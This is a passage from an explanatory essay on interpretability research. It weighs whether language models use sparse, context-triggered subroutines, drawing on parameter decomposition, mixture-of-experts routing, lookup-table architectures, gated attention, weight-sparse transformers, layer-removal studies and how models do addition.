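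Bushnaq and colleagues don't think that a good decomposition has to survive an unlimited adversarial search. Inactive circuits in superposition leak a little noise, and an adversary can choose which parts to remove so that the noise adds up, even if no ordinary text would have that effect. They have no firm answer on how much robustness to demand. They suspect that a much more robust decomposition is possible, though it might need more than 205 parts per position.

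Despite these weaknesses, this is the most direct test of selectivity so far. The parts cover both the attention and feed-forward layers, the researchers didn't choose them to suit a particular behaviour, and the test removes thousands of them at once.

The number of parts in use also doesn't depend much on how many the method is allowed. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied that limit from half to four times the original, the number in use, counted slightly differently, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. By contrast, transcoders with more features used nearly all of them, mostly by dividing old features into narrower ones. The 2.1% figure is therefore less arbitrary than the transcoder's one in 100,000.

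The count of 205 depends on how strongly the method rewards sparse answers, so it isn't a fixed property of the model. A heavier penalty on importance should produce a smaller count and a higher loss.

The network that estimates importance also has access to activations from every layer of the model, which no part of the model has. It can mark a part in layer 0 as unneeded because of activations in layer 3. A low count therefore doesn't show that the model itself switches the other parts off.

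The library is also smaller than one might expect from the hypothesis. The decomposition uses 9,972 subcomponents, fewer than the model's 12,288 neurons, although the method had room for about four times as many subcomponents as it used. This could be because a small model has little to store, or because the method merges subcomponents that it should separate. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of merging in some decompositions, where one subcomponent seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether its dot product with the input was positive or negative. They added a penalty on subcomponents that are important too often, to encourage splitting.

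### Parts that never switch off

Some parts are important on almost every token. In layer 1, one subcomponent of the query matrix, which helps determine what a head looks for, is important on 96.7% of tokens. Its counterpart in the key matrix, which determines what the query is matched against at each position, is important on 99.8%. Together they make heads attend to recent tokens. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in all the heads that had attended to them. In this model, several heads share the behavior that earlier studies attributed to a "previous-token head".

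These two parts are hardly context-triggered, and most of the attention scores in the layer involve at least one of them. The same query subcomponent also works with a more selective key subcomponent, which responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks and is important on 16% of tokens. In that pairing, the query subcomponent is always active, and the context determines which earlier tokens it matches.

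Another query subcomponent in layer 1 has a trigger with two conditions. It responds strongly to verbs such as "is", "seems" and "remains", but it usually becomes important only if "it", "there" or "here" came earlier, as in "there is a problem". After "she" or "they", it generally still responds but isn't important. This is because attention multiplies the query's response by the key's. Two key subcomponents respond to "it", "there" and similar words, and when neither responds, the product stays small.

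This is gating by recognisable context, and both conditions have been identified. The gating is rather crude, because the verb sometimes matches an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by changing one subcomponent. Several subcomponents in layer 2 respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiling face, but hardly at all to colons elsewhere. The researchers changed the writing vector of one of them so that it promoted the letter "o", and the model began to complete emoticons as surprised faces. An adapter (a small set of extra weights) trained on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects, and the researchers chose this task because the relevant parts looked unusually clean. Still, the edit kept a trigger the model had learned and replaced only its output, which is close to editing one entry in a library.

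Most of the parts described deal with grammar, punctuation and formatting, which is unsurprising in such a small model. The decomposition therefore provides little evidence on whether triggered parts deliver stored facts.

### Closing an angle bracket

Given the text "< u , v", the model assigns a probability of 0.547 to a closing angle bracket. To find out how, Bushnaq and colleagues re-estimated the importance of each subcomponent for this prediction alone and kept only those needed under both random and adversarial removal. This left 158, counting a subcomponent separately at each position where it appears. They then used gradients to estimate how strongly each one affects the others.

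1. In layer 1, the query subcomponent that is almost always on makes the position of "v" attend to recent tokens, including the opening bracket. Eight subcomponents there supply information to be copied, and three of them respond mainly to angle brackets.
2. Five subcomponents write the result at "v". One is mostly active while an angle bracket remains open, and another is active in code and markup.
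3. In layer 2, this information helps to activate two query subcomponents at "v" that look for an opening bracket or quotation mark. They find the opening bracket again, and attention copies more detail about it.
4. Feed-forward subcomponents in layers 2 and 3 use the copied information to promote the closing angle bracket.

In the third step, the result of one retrieval helps trigger another, as the claim about coupling predicts. However, both retrievals take information from the prompt rather than facts learned in training.

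Removing parts from the original model shows which stages matter.

| Subcomponents removed | Probability of the closing angle bracket |
|---|---|
| None | 0.547 |
| Layer 1 attention outputs at "v" | 0.015 |
| Layer 2 attention outputs at "v" | 0.02 |
| Layer 3 attention outputs at "v", except one | 0.498 |
| Main feed-forward subcomponent in layer 2 | 0.243 |
| Main feed-forward subcomponent in layer 3 | 0.158 |
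| Both of these feed-forward subcomponents | 0.046 |

The exception in layer 3 is a subcomponent that appears to set the overall size of later activations. Removing it essentially destroys the prediction, but probably not because it holds information about brackets.

Without the layer 2 outputs, the model still predicts a bracket but no longer singles out the right type. The probability of a closing round bracket, for example, rises from 0.079 to 0.279. The second retrieval therefore helps determine which type of bracket the model predicts.

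The evidence that the first retrieval triggers the second is weaker. It comes from the gradients, which measure only the effect of small changes on this one prompt. Removing the layer 1 outputs nearly eliminates the right answer, but those outputs also feed other parts of the model directly. Path patching could isolate the triggering effect by blocking only the route from layer 1 to the layer 2 query.

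Bushnaq and colleagues also built a smaller graph, without random or adversarial removal, that needs only 14 subcomponents to predict the closing bracket. In this simpler account, information about the opening bracket passes through attention in layer 2 to the feed-forward subcomponents, and its main path bypasses attention in layer 1. But the graph does not show the coupling between the two layers, and it fails completely when an adversary can turn other subcomponents back on.

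The same thing happened with the prompt "The princess lost", after which the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Six subcomponents are enough to raise it to 0.895. Two together detect the verb and suggest a pronoun, and the other four represent that a princess is female. But with an adversary, the probability falls below 0.0005. A graph of 150 subcomponents keeps it at 0.443, although that test allowed the adversary only four steps.

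The six parts do better than the whole model because they leave out everything that supports other continuations. Small graphs like these show that a few parts can produce an answer, but not that the model needs only a few. The same limit applies to many earlier circuit studies, because most of them removed everything outside the circuit at once and never tried other combinations.

Even the larger graphs suggest that related inputs share most of their subcomponents. The graph for "The prince lost" has 160 subcomponents, including 95 of the 150 in the princess graph at the same positions. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the princess prompt with only the six main parts from the prince prompt, the model answered "his". They suggest that the model predicts a male pronoun unless something contradicts it.

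### Counting neurons in larger models

Nobody has decomposed GPT-3 in this way, and it has about 2,600 times as many weights as the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. In models larger than theirs, researchers have counted neurons instead, which is a cruder measure.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Each layer of this model contains many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts raised the loss by only 2.9%. For comparison, running only the 205 subcomponents in the small model raised its loss by about 8.5%.

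Tigges and colleagues also tested what triggers neurons. AI agents experimented on a neuron and described it, and another model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage. That model was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random texts, which is an easy comparison. A harder test was to predict strong activations token by token from the descriptions. Replacing the real activations with the predicted ones repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. Most neurons had only one job, or one that mattered far more than the rest.

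A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), points out that the removal figure leaves out an expert that runs on every token. With that expert included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, and choosing the neurons better still requires 12%. The post then measures 23 open models, again allowing loss to rise by at most 2.9%. The table covers the post's four families of models without experts.

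| Family | Weights, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

As the models grow, they need a smaller share of their neurons (falling from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3) but more neurons in total. If GPT-3 needed the same share as the largest Gemma 3 model, it would use about a million of its 4.7 million neurons for each token. This is only a rough estimate, because GPT-3 has a different activation function. That result would fit the hypothesis that most neurons are dispensable on any one input, but a million neurons is far more than a handful of routines.

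The two kinds of count are compatible if each subroutine covers many neurons. Researchers would have to decompose a large model to find out whether it works that way, but two of the main interpretability teams have moved away from that goal. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems.

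A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to explain models fully by dividing them into interpretable components. Lindsey's reasons include the need to catch misbehaviour in systems already in use and investigate its causes. That need exists whether or not models are built from separable parts, so the shift is at most weak evidence against the hypothesis.

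## Models built or retrained with explicit lookup

Designers can also build separable parts into a model instead of looking for them afterwards. Some recent language models run only a few blocks of weights for each token, and others read from a table indexed by the text. If such a model outperforms an ordinary one of the same size, conditional lookup is useful and a model can learn to control it during training. But the designers built in the lookup, so its success doesn't show that a dense model such as GPT-3, which uses all its weights on every token, has learned anything similar.

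### Choosing a few experts for each token

The Qwen model that Tigges and colleagues studied is a mixture of experts, in which a router picks a few small feed-forward networks, the experts, for each token. The router holds one reading vector per expert. It takes the dot product of each vector with the residual stream, turns the scores into proportions with a softmax, and runs only the experts with the highest proportions. The layer's output is

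y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x)

where the sum covers the chosen experts, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ is its proportion. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b runs four of the 32 experts in each layer, and the open model OLMoE runs eight of 64.

This design guarantees that only some experts run for a given input, but not that a recognisable context determines which ones. Without a correction, a router tends to send nearly everything to a few experts, so training usually includes a penalty for uneven use. Some routing decisions may therefore depend more on balancing the load than on the text.

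The developers of Mixtral, an early open model of this kind, reported in 2024 that they saw no obvious link between experts and topics. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that experts specialise in narrow tasks instead. For hundreds of experts in three models, they collected the passages where an expert added most to the residual stream and had a language model describe the expert's job in a sentence. The jobs included closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, completing the names of chemicals, and filling in the rules of role-playing games. When a second language model tested the descriptions on other passages, most had an F1 score above 0.8. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and rewards both finding the true cases and avoiding false ones.)

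Herbst and colleagues also wrote new sentences to fit the descriptions. In "the elephant in the room", for example, one expert should run at the second "the" and promote "room". They tested 30 experts in OLMoE, and in most cases the expert was among the eight largest contributors to the target word. Only eight experts run at a time, so this shows little more than that the expert ran. But a randomly chosen expert would run only one time in eight, so the descriptions do predict when experts run. The control test is less informative, because the expert stayed idle 80% of the time on sentences written for other experts, and a random expert would be idle about 87% of the time.

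Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, came to a different conclusion. They used sparse autoencoder features to predict the router's choices, took the 20 most useful features for each expert, and sorted all the features into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert's 20 features would fall into one cluster if it had a single topic, and into about 16.6 if features were assigned at random. The average was 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. One expert responded to preprocessor directives in C and C++ and to herbs and spices.

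Lasy and colleagues explain this with an argument others have made for superposition. Programming and cooking rarely appear in the same text, so routines for both can share an expert without interfering much. The penalty for uneven use may have a similar effect. If a batch of training text covers only a few topics, the router has to spread each topic over many experts.

Lasy and colleagues tested descriptions made by Herbst's method on a wider range of text, and the average F1 score was 0.38 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 for OLMoE. Their own longer descriptions, which list many triggers per expert, scored 0.49 and 0.60. Part of the gap with the original scores comes from the design of the tests, because always answering "active" would score 0.67 on Herbst and colleagues' test and 0.26 on the later one.

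The two results may also be compatible, because an expert could run for many unrelated reasons but contribute strongly for only one of them. A description of its largest contributions would then be accurate but incomplete. Lists of the examples that most activate a neuron can be incomplete in the same way. The unit of routing also affects how experts specialise. According to the survey *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025), models that route a whole input at once tend to group experts by topic, while routing each token separately leads to finer specialisation.

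So even when the architecture has separate experts that switch on and off, each expert seems to hold many subroutines.

Researchers have also divided up dense layers after training. An early method, MoEfication, sorted a trained model's neurons into groups that tend to fire together and added a router to choose among the groups. It exploited the sparse firing of ReLU models such as T5. MoEfication bears more directly on the hypothesis than a mixture of experts trained from scratch, because its groups consist of the dense model's own neurons. But neurons can fire together without doing a recognisable shared job. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) later trained sparsely active experts to replace layers of GPT-2 and Pythia. Some of these experts specialised moderately, for example in punctuation, months or online games.

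### Tables indexed by the text

A trainable memory layer explicitly implements the key-value reading of a feed-forward layer. It compares a query from the residual stream with a very large set of keys, but reads only the few values whose keys match best. Product keys, introduced in 2019, make this search practical. The layer splits the query in two and compares each half with its own set of, for example, 1,000 half-keys. Each pairing of half-keys from the two sets forms a key, so 2,000 comparisons are enough to search a million keys. Training sets the keys and values, but context still determines which values the layer retrieves, because the query depends on it.

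DeepSeek's Engram uses a more literal trigger. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, describe a module that looks up the last two or three tokens in a huge table of learned vectors. When a text reaches the end of "Princess of Wales", the module works as follows:

1. It ignores differences such as capitalisation, so that variants of the phrase share an entry.
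2. Several hash functions turn the phrase into row numbers, and the module reads those rows. Two phrases may share a row by accident, but they are unlikely to share all of them.
3. A gate compares the retrieved vector with the residual stream and multiplies the result by a number between 0 and 1.

The gate is

α = σ(h·k/√d)

where h is the residual stream and k is a transformed copy of the retrieved vector, both rescaled to a standard size, d is their length, and σ is the logistic function. The wording alone triggers the lookup. The wider context only controls how much of the retrieved vector enters the stream.

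Cheng and colleagues tested whether this helps by training two models on the same 262 billion tokens. Each had 26.7 billion weights and used 3.8 billion of them per token. One was an ordinary mixture of experts with 72 routed experts per layer. The other had 55 routed experts per layer and used the saved weights for an Engram table of 5.7 billion weights.

| Test | Without Engram | With Engram |
|---|---|---|
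| MMLU (school and professional subjects) | 57.4% | 60.4% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 48.8% | 50.7% |
| PopQA (facts about people and things) | 19.2% | 19.4% |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 50.9% | 55.9% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 28.3% | 30.7% |

Cheng and colleagues think that the table saves the early layers from having to assemble common phrases, which leaves more layers for other work. Pythia's first layers do this kind of assembly when they join an athlete's first name and surname. If the table only stored facts, one would expect the largest gains on TriviaQA and PopQA. In support of their explanation, Cheng and colleagues found that the internal vectors at layer 5 of the model with Engram were most similar to those at about layer 12 of the model without it.

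Lookup could not replace computation, though. Smaller models did best when the table had 20 to 25% of the weights not used for a given token. Once its share passed about 60%, the model did worse than one with no table.

Cheng and colleagues also switched the table off in the finished model. The model kept only 29% of its TriviaQA score but 93% of its score on C3, a reading test whose answers are in the text. They conclude that the table is the model's main store of facts. They acknowledge that some of the loss may come from the sudden change, since the model had never run without the table. Yet the model trained without a table scored only 1.9 points below the intact one on TriviaQA, so it must have stored most of the same knowledge elsewhere. Where a model stores facts depends on its architecture, so the switch-off test is weak evidence of where a dense model stores them.

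The gate appears to be useful, since removing it was among the most harmful changes to the design. It tends to open at the end of names such as "Alexander the Great" and set phrases such as "By the way". However, the model computes eight gate values per token, and Cheng and colleagues displayed the ones that best matched such patterns. A single Engram module worked better in layer 2 than in layer 1, probably because the gate depends on context gathered by at least one round of attention.

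### Feed-forward layers without context

Apple's MemoryLLM comes close to a direct test of whether feed-forward layers need context to decide what to retrieve. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryLLM*, trained transformers in which attention works normally but every feed-forward layer reads only the current token's original entry in the input table. If X₀ is that entry and X_L is the residual stream at layer L, then

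X_{L+1} = X_L + Attn(X_L) + FFN_L(X₀)

In such a model, "bank" produces the same feed-forward output in a text about rivers as in one about loans. After training, one can calculate the outputs for the whole vocabulary and store them in a table, so running the model takes far fewer weights.

The next table gives results after 50 billion training tokens. Perplexity measures prediction error. At a perplexity of 20, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

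| Model | Total weights | Weights still to run | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 737 million | 737 million | 19.73 |
| MemoryLLM | 737 million | 245 million | 22.08 |
| MemoryLLM | 1,208 million | 402 million | 20.93 |
| Standard | 265 million | 265 million | 23.19 |

At equal total size, removing context from the feed-forward layers raised perplexity from 19.73 to 22.08, which means the model typically gave the correct token about 11% less probability. Context-dependent firing in these layers therefore matters, but a transformer can do surprisingly well without it.

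The 11% is an imperfect measure of triggering. MemoryLLM's feed-forward layers don't receive one another's outputs either, so the design also rules out chains in which one feed-forward layer triggers the next. But the model was trained from scratch under this restriction, and its attention heads may have learned to do work that feed-forward layers do in a standard model. Removing context from a model that has already been trained would probably do much more damage.

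A compromise called Flex-MemoryLLM gives each layer a small module that takes the residual stream as input, while the rest of the feed-forward weights receive no context. With five-eighths of the feed-forward weights context-free, a model of about 1.2 billion weights closely matched a standard one after training on 150 billion tokens. Jaiswal and colleagues describe the small module as linear. If it has no activation function, context can't switch neurons on and off within it, so any such switching must happen in the attention heads.

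They also weakened the feed-forward layers of a trained MemoryLLM. Halving the layers' output cut accuracy by 39% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but by only 1 to 11% on four tests they class as reasoning. They conclude that recall depends more on these layers than reasoning does. But two of the reasoning scores had almost no room to fall. The unweakened model scored 52% on WinoGrande, where guessing between the two options would score about 50%, and 62% on BoolQ, where always answering yes would score about the same.

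The same team's next design, *TIDE* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026), kept context as an input to the feed-forward layers and added up to 24 tables beside them, each with one vector for every token in the vocabulary. At each layer, a router uses the residual stream to set the mix of the current token's vectors. The router can also select a vector of zeros, which turns the lookup off.

With 24 tables, the average score of a 1-billion-weight model on eight tests rose from 61.4 to 63.7. With eight tables, the average rose from 59.7 to 60.7 at 750 million weights and from 67.2 to 68.3 at 3 billion. The tables are extra weights, so the comparison doesn't show that they use space better than a larger feed-forward layer would.

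In the last layer of the 1-billion model with eight tables, the router gave the off switch (the zero option) 53% of its weight for the rarest tenth of tokens and 89% for the most common tenth. The improvement in prediction was also about ten times as large for the rarest tokens. This looks like sensible lookup, since a rare name needs a stored entry more than "the" does. But the router could learn how common a token is from the token alone, so the pattern isn't evidence that context controls the switch.

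### Attention heads with a gate

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added a gate to each attention head that can switch off its output. The gate multiplies the output by numbers between 0 and 1, computed from the residual stream at the current position. In a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion weights, the share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. This supports the view that heads without a gate switch off by attending to the first token.

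The model also predicted text better. Qiu and colleagues compared several kinds of gate, which helps separate the benefit of context from the benefit of having a gate.

| Gate on the heads' output | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 6.026 |
| Fixed values, the same for every input | 5.917 |
| Set by context, but never below one half | 5.900 |
| Set by context, one value per head | 5.792 |
| Set by context, one value per entry of the output | 5.761 |

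About two-fifths of the full improvement came from fixed values, which can't switch anything on or off in response to the text. The rest required gates that respond to context, and most of that benefit disappeared if the gates couldn't close. The best gate had an average value of 0.116, with most values near zero. (Larger weights elsewhere could make up for some of the reduction, so this doesn't mean that the heads lose 88% of their influence.)

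The best version added only 201 million weights and less than 2% to the running time, and the version with one value per head added 1.6 million weights. Using 201 million weights for extra heads instead reduced perplexity only to 5.953. In dense models with 1.7 billion weights, Qiu and colleagues narrowed the feed-forward layers to keep the total size equal. Perplexity fell less in these models, from 6.180 to 6.130 after 3.5 trillion tokens.

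These results show that gating by context is useful enough that models learn it during training when the architecture makes it easy. They also suggest that ordinary attention heads are rather poor at it, because an explicit gate should have helped less if standard heads could already switch off cleanly.

### Transformers with few connections

Another way to get separable parts is to remove most connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then reads from and writes to just a few entries of the residual stream, so a routine cannot easily spread over many neurons.

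For each of 20 simple tasks, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest circuit, or set of parts, that could do the task with everything else frozen at its average value. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the parts in a circuit badly damaged performance on its task, so the rest of the model could not adequately replace them.

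A circuit with only nine connections determines whether the model closes a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. An opening quotation mark triggers two neurons in the first layer. One responds to either kind of mark, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text.

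Another circuit determines whether to close one bracket or two at the end of a list. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far, and a later head switches on only when the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute the average, and the model did fail on long nested lists. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. This is a rare case where a mechanism found in a specially built model could be used to predict the behaviour of ordinary ones correctly, although a different mechanism could cause the same error.

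Gao and colleagues call these models "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and think they are unlikely ever to match the best models. At a fixed size, removing more connections makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Making the models larger eases this trade-off, but nobody has yet kept circuits this readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The tasks also concern code syntax, so the circuits provide little evidence about stored facts.

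Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether specific contexts trigger individual weights in the feed-forward layers. They removed a weight, found the tokens whose predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. Then they restored the weight only where the rule applied. A good rule had to undo at least 75% of the damage, while restoring the weight everywhere else could undo at most 25%. The rule also had to work on new text and apply to no more than half of all positions. Unlike a list of top examples, this tests both that the weight matters where the rule applies and that it matters much less elsewhere.

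Rules passed reliably for 15% of the nonzero weights in one of Gao's sparse models. In two models with the same architecture trained on simple stories, the figures were 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one. In Pythia-70M, an ordinary dense model, the figure was 0.4%. Many weights had too little effect to test a rule properly, but even among the high-impact weights in the sparse models, only about a quarter had a rule that passed.

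## Removing layers, swapping them, and tasks with nothing to look up

Few individual weights in an ordinary dense model have a trigger that anyone can describe, so other accounts of what the layers do remain possible. One is that every layer slightly improves a single guess about the next word. If so, the model should have a rough guess early on, and removing almost any one layer should do little harm.

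### A guess after every layer

Researchers read these guesses with the logit lens. Logits are the scores that a transformer gives the vocabulary entries after its last layer, and the lens calculates such scores after an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers added nothing. Geva and colleagues used it to look for facts in the vector for "Iron Man".

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, applied the lens to the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B. They compared the five most likely tokens after each layer with the final five. The overlap began to rise sharply only around the middle of the network, so gradual refinement describes the upper half much better than the lower half.

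Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's activations whether a word such as "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy peaked near the middle layers, where the logit lens still showed a very uncertain prediction. The lower half of the model had identified the word's meaning, but the model had not yet used it to predict the next word. Some of the uncertainty may come from the lens itself, which is only approximate at that depth.

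A guess that improves smoothly is compatible with all four claims. If neurons in ten layers each responded to part of the context and raised the score of "Nuneaton" a little, the lens would show a smooth rise. That rise would be evidence only against the idea that the model retrieves the fact in a single step.

### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad and colleagues also tested how much each layer matters in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, with 12 to 48 layers. They either deleted one layer or swapped two neighbouring layers. Without retraining, the models kept 72 to 95% of their original top predictions. Disturbing the first layer, however, ruined the predictions of every model, and swapping the last two layers did the same in some models. In the middle of the network, swapping did less harm than deleting.

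This seems to be evidence against a chain of triggers, but only limited evidence. If layer 20 supplies "George Eliot" and layer 21 depends on that name to find her birthplace, running layer 21 first should break the chain. However, swapping neighbouring layers disturbs only the links between them, so a link from layer 20 to layer 30 would remain. Deleting a layer breaks every link through it, but a given prediction may not depend on that layer.

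Suppose each prediction in a 48-layer model depends on three layers, and different predictions depend on different layers. Deleting a random layer would then leave about 94% of predictions intact, even if the model had no redundancy. The results therefore limit how many layers a typical prediction can depend on, but they don't show that the layers are interchangeable.

Redundant components would make a chain even more robust. Lad and colleagues suggest that residual connections let training build shallow sub-networks that run in parallel and support the same output. Self-repair, in which other components compensate for a missing one, also suggests redundancy. For example, if layers 18 and 23 both held the link from *Middlemarch* to George Eliot, the model could lose either layer and still retrieve the link from the other.

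So the experiment weakens one form of the coupling claim, that a long chain runs through nearly every layer and every link is essential. It does not test the claims about selectivity, triggering or content, because it removes or moves thousands of neurons at once and cannot show which of them mattered for a given input.

Predicting most words in ordinary text probably doesn't require a chain of dependent steps. Csordás and colleagues point out that earlier studies of skipped and reordered layers all found mathematics much more sensitive than other tasks. In one of those studies, removing half of a model's layers had little effect on a general knowledge test but hurt its mathematics. One would expect this if later layers use the results of earlier ones in tasks with several dependent steps.

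Lad and colleagues combine their results with earlier work into four proposed stages.

| Stage | What the layers do | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Join nearby tokens into words and names | Early heads read mostly from nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Work out properties such as a word's meaning in context | Classifiers improve while the logit lens remains uncertain |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn these properties into candidates for the next token | Neurons that promote particular tokens become common |
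| Residual sharpening | Suppress unlikely candidates | Neurons that suppress particular tokens outnumber those that promote them |

The third stage differs most from the library picture because many neurons contribute to each prediction. Lad and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing", using either one neuron or a small group. The classifiers that used a group did better, and sometimes beat the model itself, though that comparison is a little unfair because the classifiers had only this one task to learn. The result weakens the case for selectivity if one expects a single neuron to determine the prediction, but not if a subroutine can consist of many neurons.

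Another measurement suggests that the layers aren't copies of one another. When a feed-forward layer in the upper half of the two models examined most closely was swapped with its neighbour, its output to the residual stream stayed much the same and bore little resemblance to what the neighbour normally produced. The stages are only averages, and Lad and colleagues warn that their boundaries are approximate, that one layer may take part in several stages, and that individual tokens may follow different routes.

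### How much the upper layers add

If one layer triggers another, skipping the first should change what the second does. Csordás and colleagues skipped each layer of Llama 3.1 70B in turn, mostly on school mathematics problems, and measured the change in every later layer's output. Skipping a layer in the lower half often had a large effect on later layers. Skipping one in the upper half had little effect on them, although it mattered just as much for the current prediction.

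They then skipped layers only at earlier positions in the text and measured the effect on later positions. Skipping layers in the upper half had almost no effect on later positions, except for a few layers at the very top. Each upper layer thus seems to make a separate contribution to the next word, which other layers and later positions mostly don't reuse.

This is the most direct evidence against strong coupling in the upper half of a network. It doesn't count against the other three claims, since a neuron in layer 60 could still recognise a narrow context and supply a stored fact without triggering anything further. There were also exceptions to the weak coupling. When Csordás and colleagues measured only the direct effect of one layer on another, a few widely separated pairs stood out, as they would if the layers contained something like a previous-token head and an induction head.

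Csordás and colleagues also expected questions with more hops to rely on later layers, but they found no such shift. Harder mathematics problems didn't use more depth either. The models could still have used a chain of lookups for two-hop questions, because Biran and colleagues found that when Llama 3 8B answered such questions correctly, both the bridge entity and the answer tended to appear in the lower half of the network. The missing shift is stronger evidence against longer chains, but the test used only 20 questions for each number of hops. If the models couldn't answer the longer questions without written steps, the test had no longer chains to detect.

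*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) extended these measurements to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. The share of layers before the change from computing to refining stayed roughly constant as the models grew. Neither extra training in long written reasoning nor harder problems raised it. But the location of the change depends on the measure. For the base 32-billion model on school mathematics, three measures put it at layers 46, 57 and 59 of 64. For one small model, a measure that gave layer 20 or 24 on other tasks gave layer 1 on school mathematics. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable.

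A different explanation for weak coupling is that most layers estimate the same thing and the model averages their errors. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, tested this by asking how the prediction error falls as a model gets deeper. Suppose each of ℓ layers supplies an equal share of the result and makes an independent error of typical size e. The errors partly cancel, leaving a total error of about e/√ℓ. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of this error, so

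extra loss ∝ (e/√ℓ)² = e²/ℓ

Doubling the number of layers should therefore halve the part of the loss that comes from limited depth. If the layers instead took ever smaller steps along a smooth path, a fully trained model's extra loss would in theory typically fall as 1/ℓ³, so doubling the layers would cut it to an eighth. Liu and colleagues fitted a formula to about 200 results from training the Chinchilla models and found that the depth-related loss fell as 1/ℓ raised to the power 1.2 ± 0.3. They also found that successive layers in Pythia usually push the stream in nearly unrelated directions, which doesn't look like a smooth path.

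The fit supports averaging rather than smooth refinement, but it assumes that width, depth and training data have additive effects. Liu and colleagues also accept that another mechanism could produce the same curve.

Their account is still compatible with retrieval. When they traced the Space Needle example in Pythia 12B, one group of layers appeared to gather information about the landmark and a later group to extract "Seattle". Neighbouring layers within a group could be more weakly coupled because they average their errors, while the later group still depended on the earlier one. The measurements concern whole layers, so they don't show whether the neurons inside are selective, what triggers them or what they store.

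Other results suggest that the upper half of some models does more than refine. In two models trained for *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026), which differ in where they place normalisation, removing a layer did more harm the deeper it was, apart from the first layer. *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* (2026) reports that redundant layers cluster together in some architectures and are spread throughout others. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) compares models with a null baseline and attributes the redundancy to the architecture, not to a fault in training. Because the residual stream keeps everything earlier layers wrote, it will look similar from one layer to the next, but a small addition can still decide between two close candidates.

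### Adding numbers without a table of sums

A model can answer many questions about capitals only if it has stored the answers, but it can use a general method of addition to find sums that were not in its training data. How models add is therefore a good test of whether the parts that a context triggers must retrieve stored content.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models represent each number partly by its position on several circles, like the hands of a clock. On a circle with period 10, adding one turns the hand 36°, so the hand for 7 points to 252° and the hand for 8 to 288°. Adding these angles gives 540°, the same direction as 180°, which is the position for 5, the last digit of 15.

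The last digit alone doesn't distinguish 15 from 25. A circle with period 100 does, because its hand turns 3.6° per step and so points to 54° for 15 and 90° for 25. Neighbouring numbers are close together on this circle, so small errors matter more. It is therefore useful for the approximate size, while the circle with period 10 gives the exact last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark used periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, together with a straight line for size, which turns each circle into a helix.

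To check that the models use this shape, the researchers replaced the activation for one number with a point on the fitted helix. In GPT-J, this raised the right answer's score by up to 7.21 points, compared with 8.34 for the original activation and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. Attention heads move the two numbers to the end of the prompt, feed-forward layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for their sum, and later layers mostly turn it into an answer.

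Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two angles. They suspect that it uses identities such as

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

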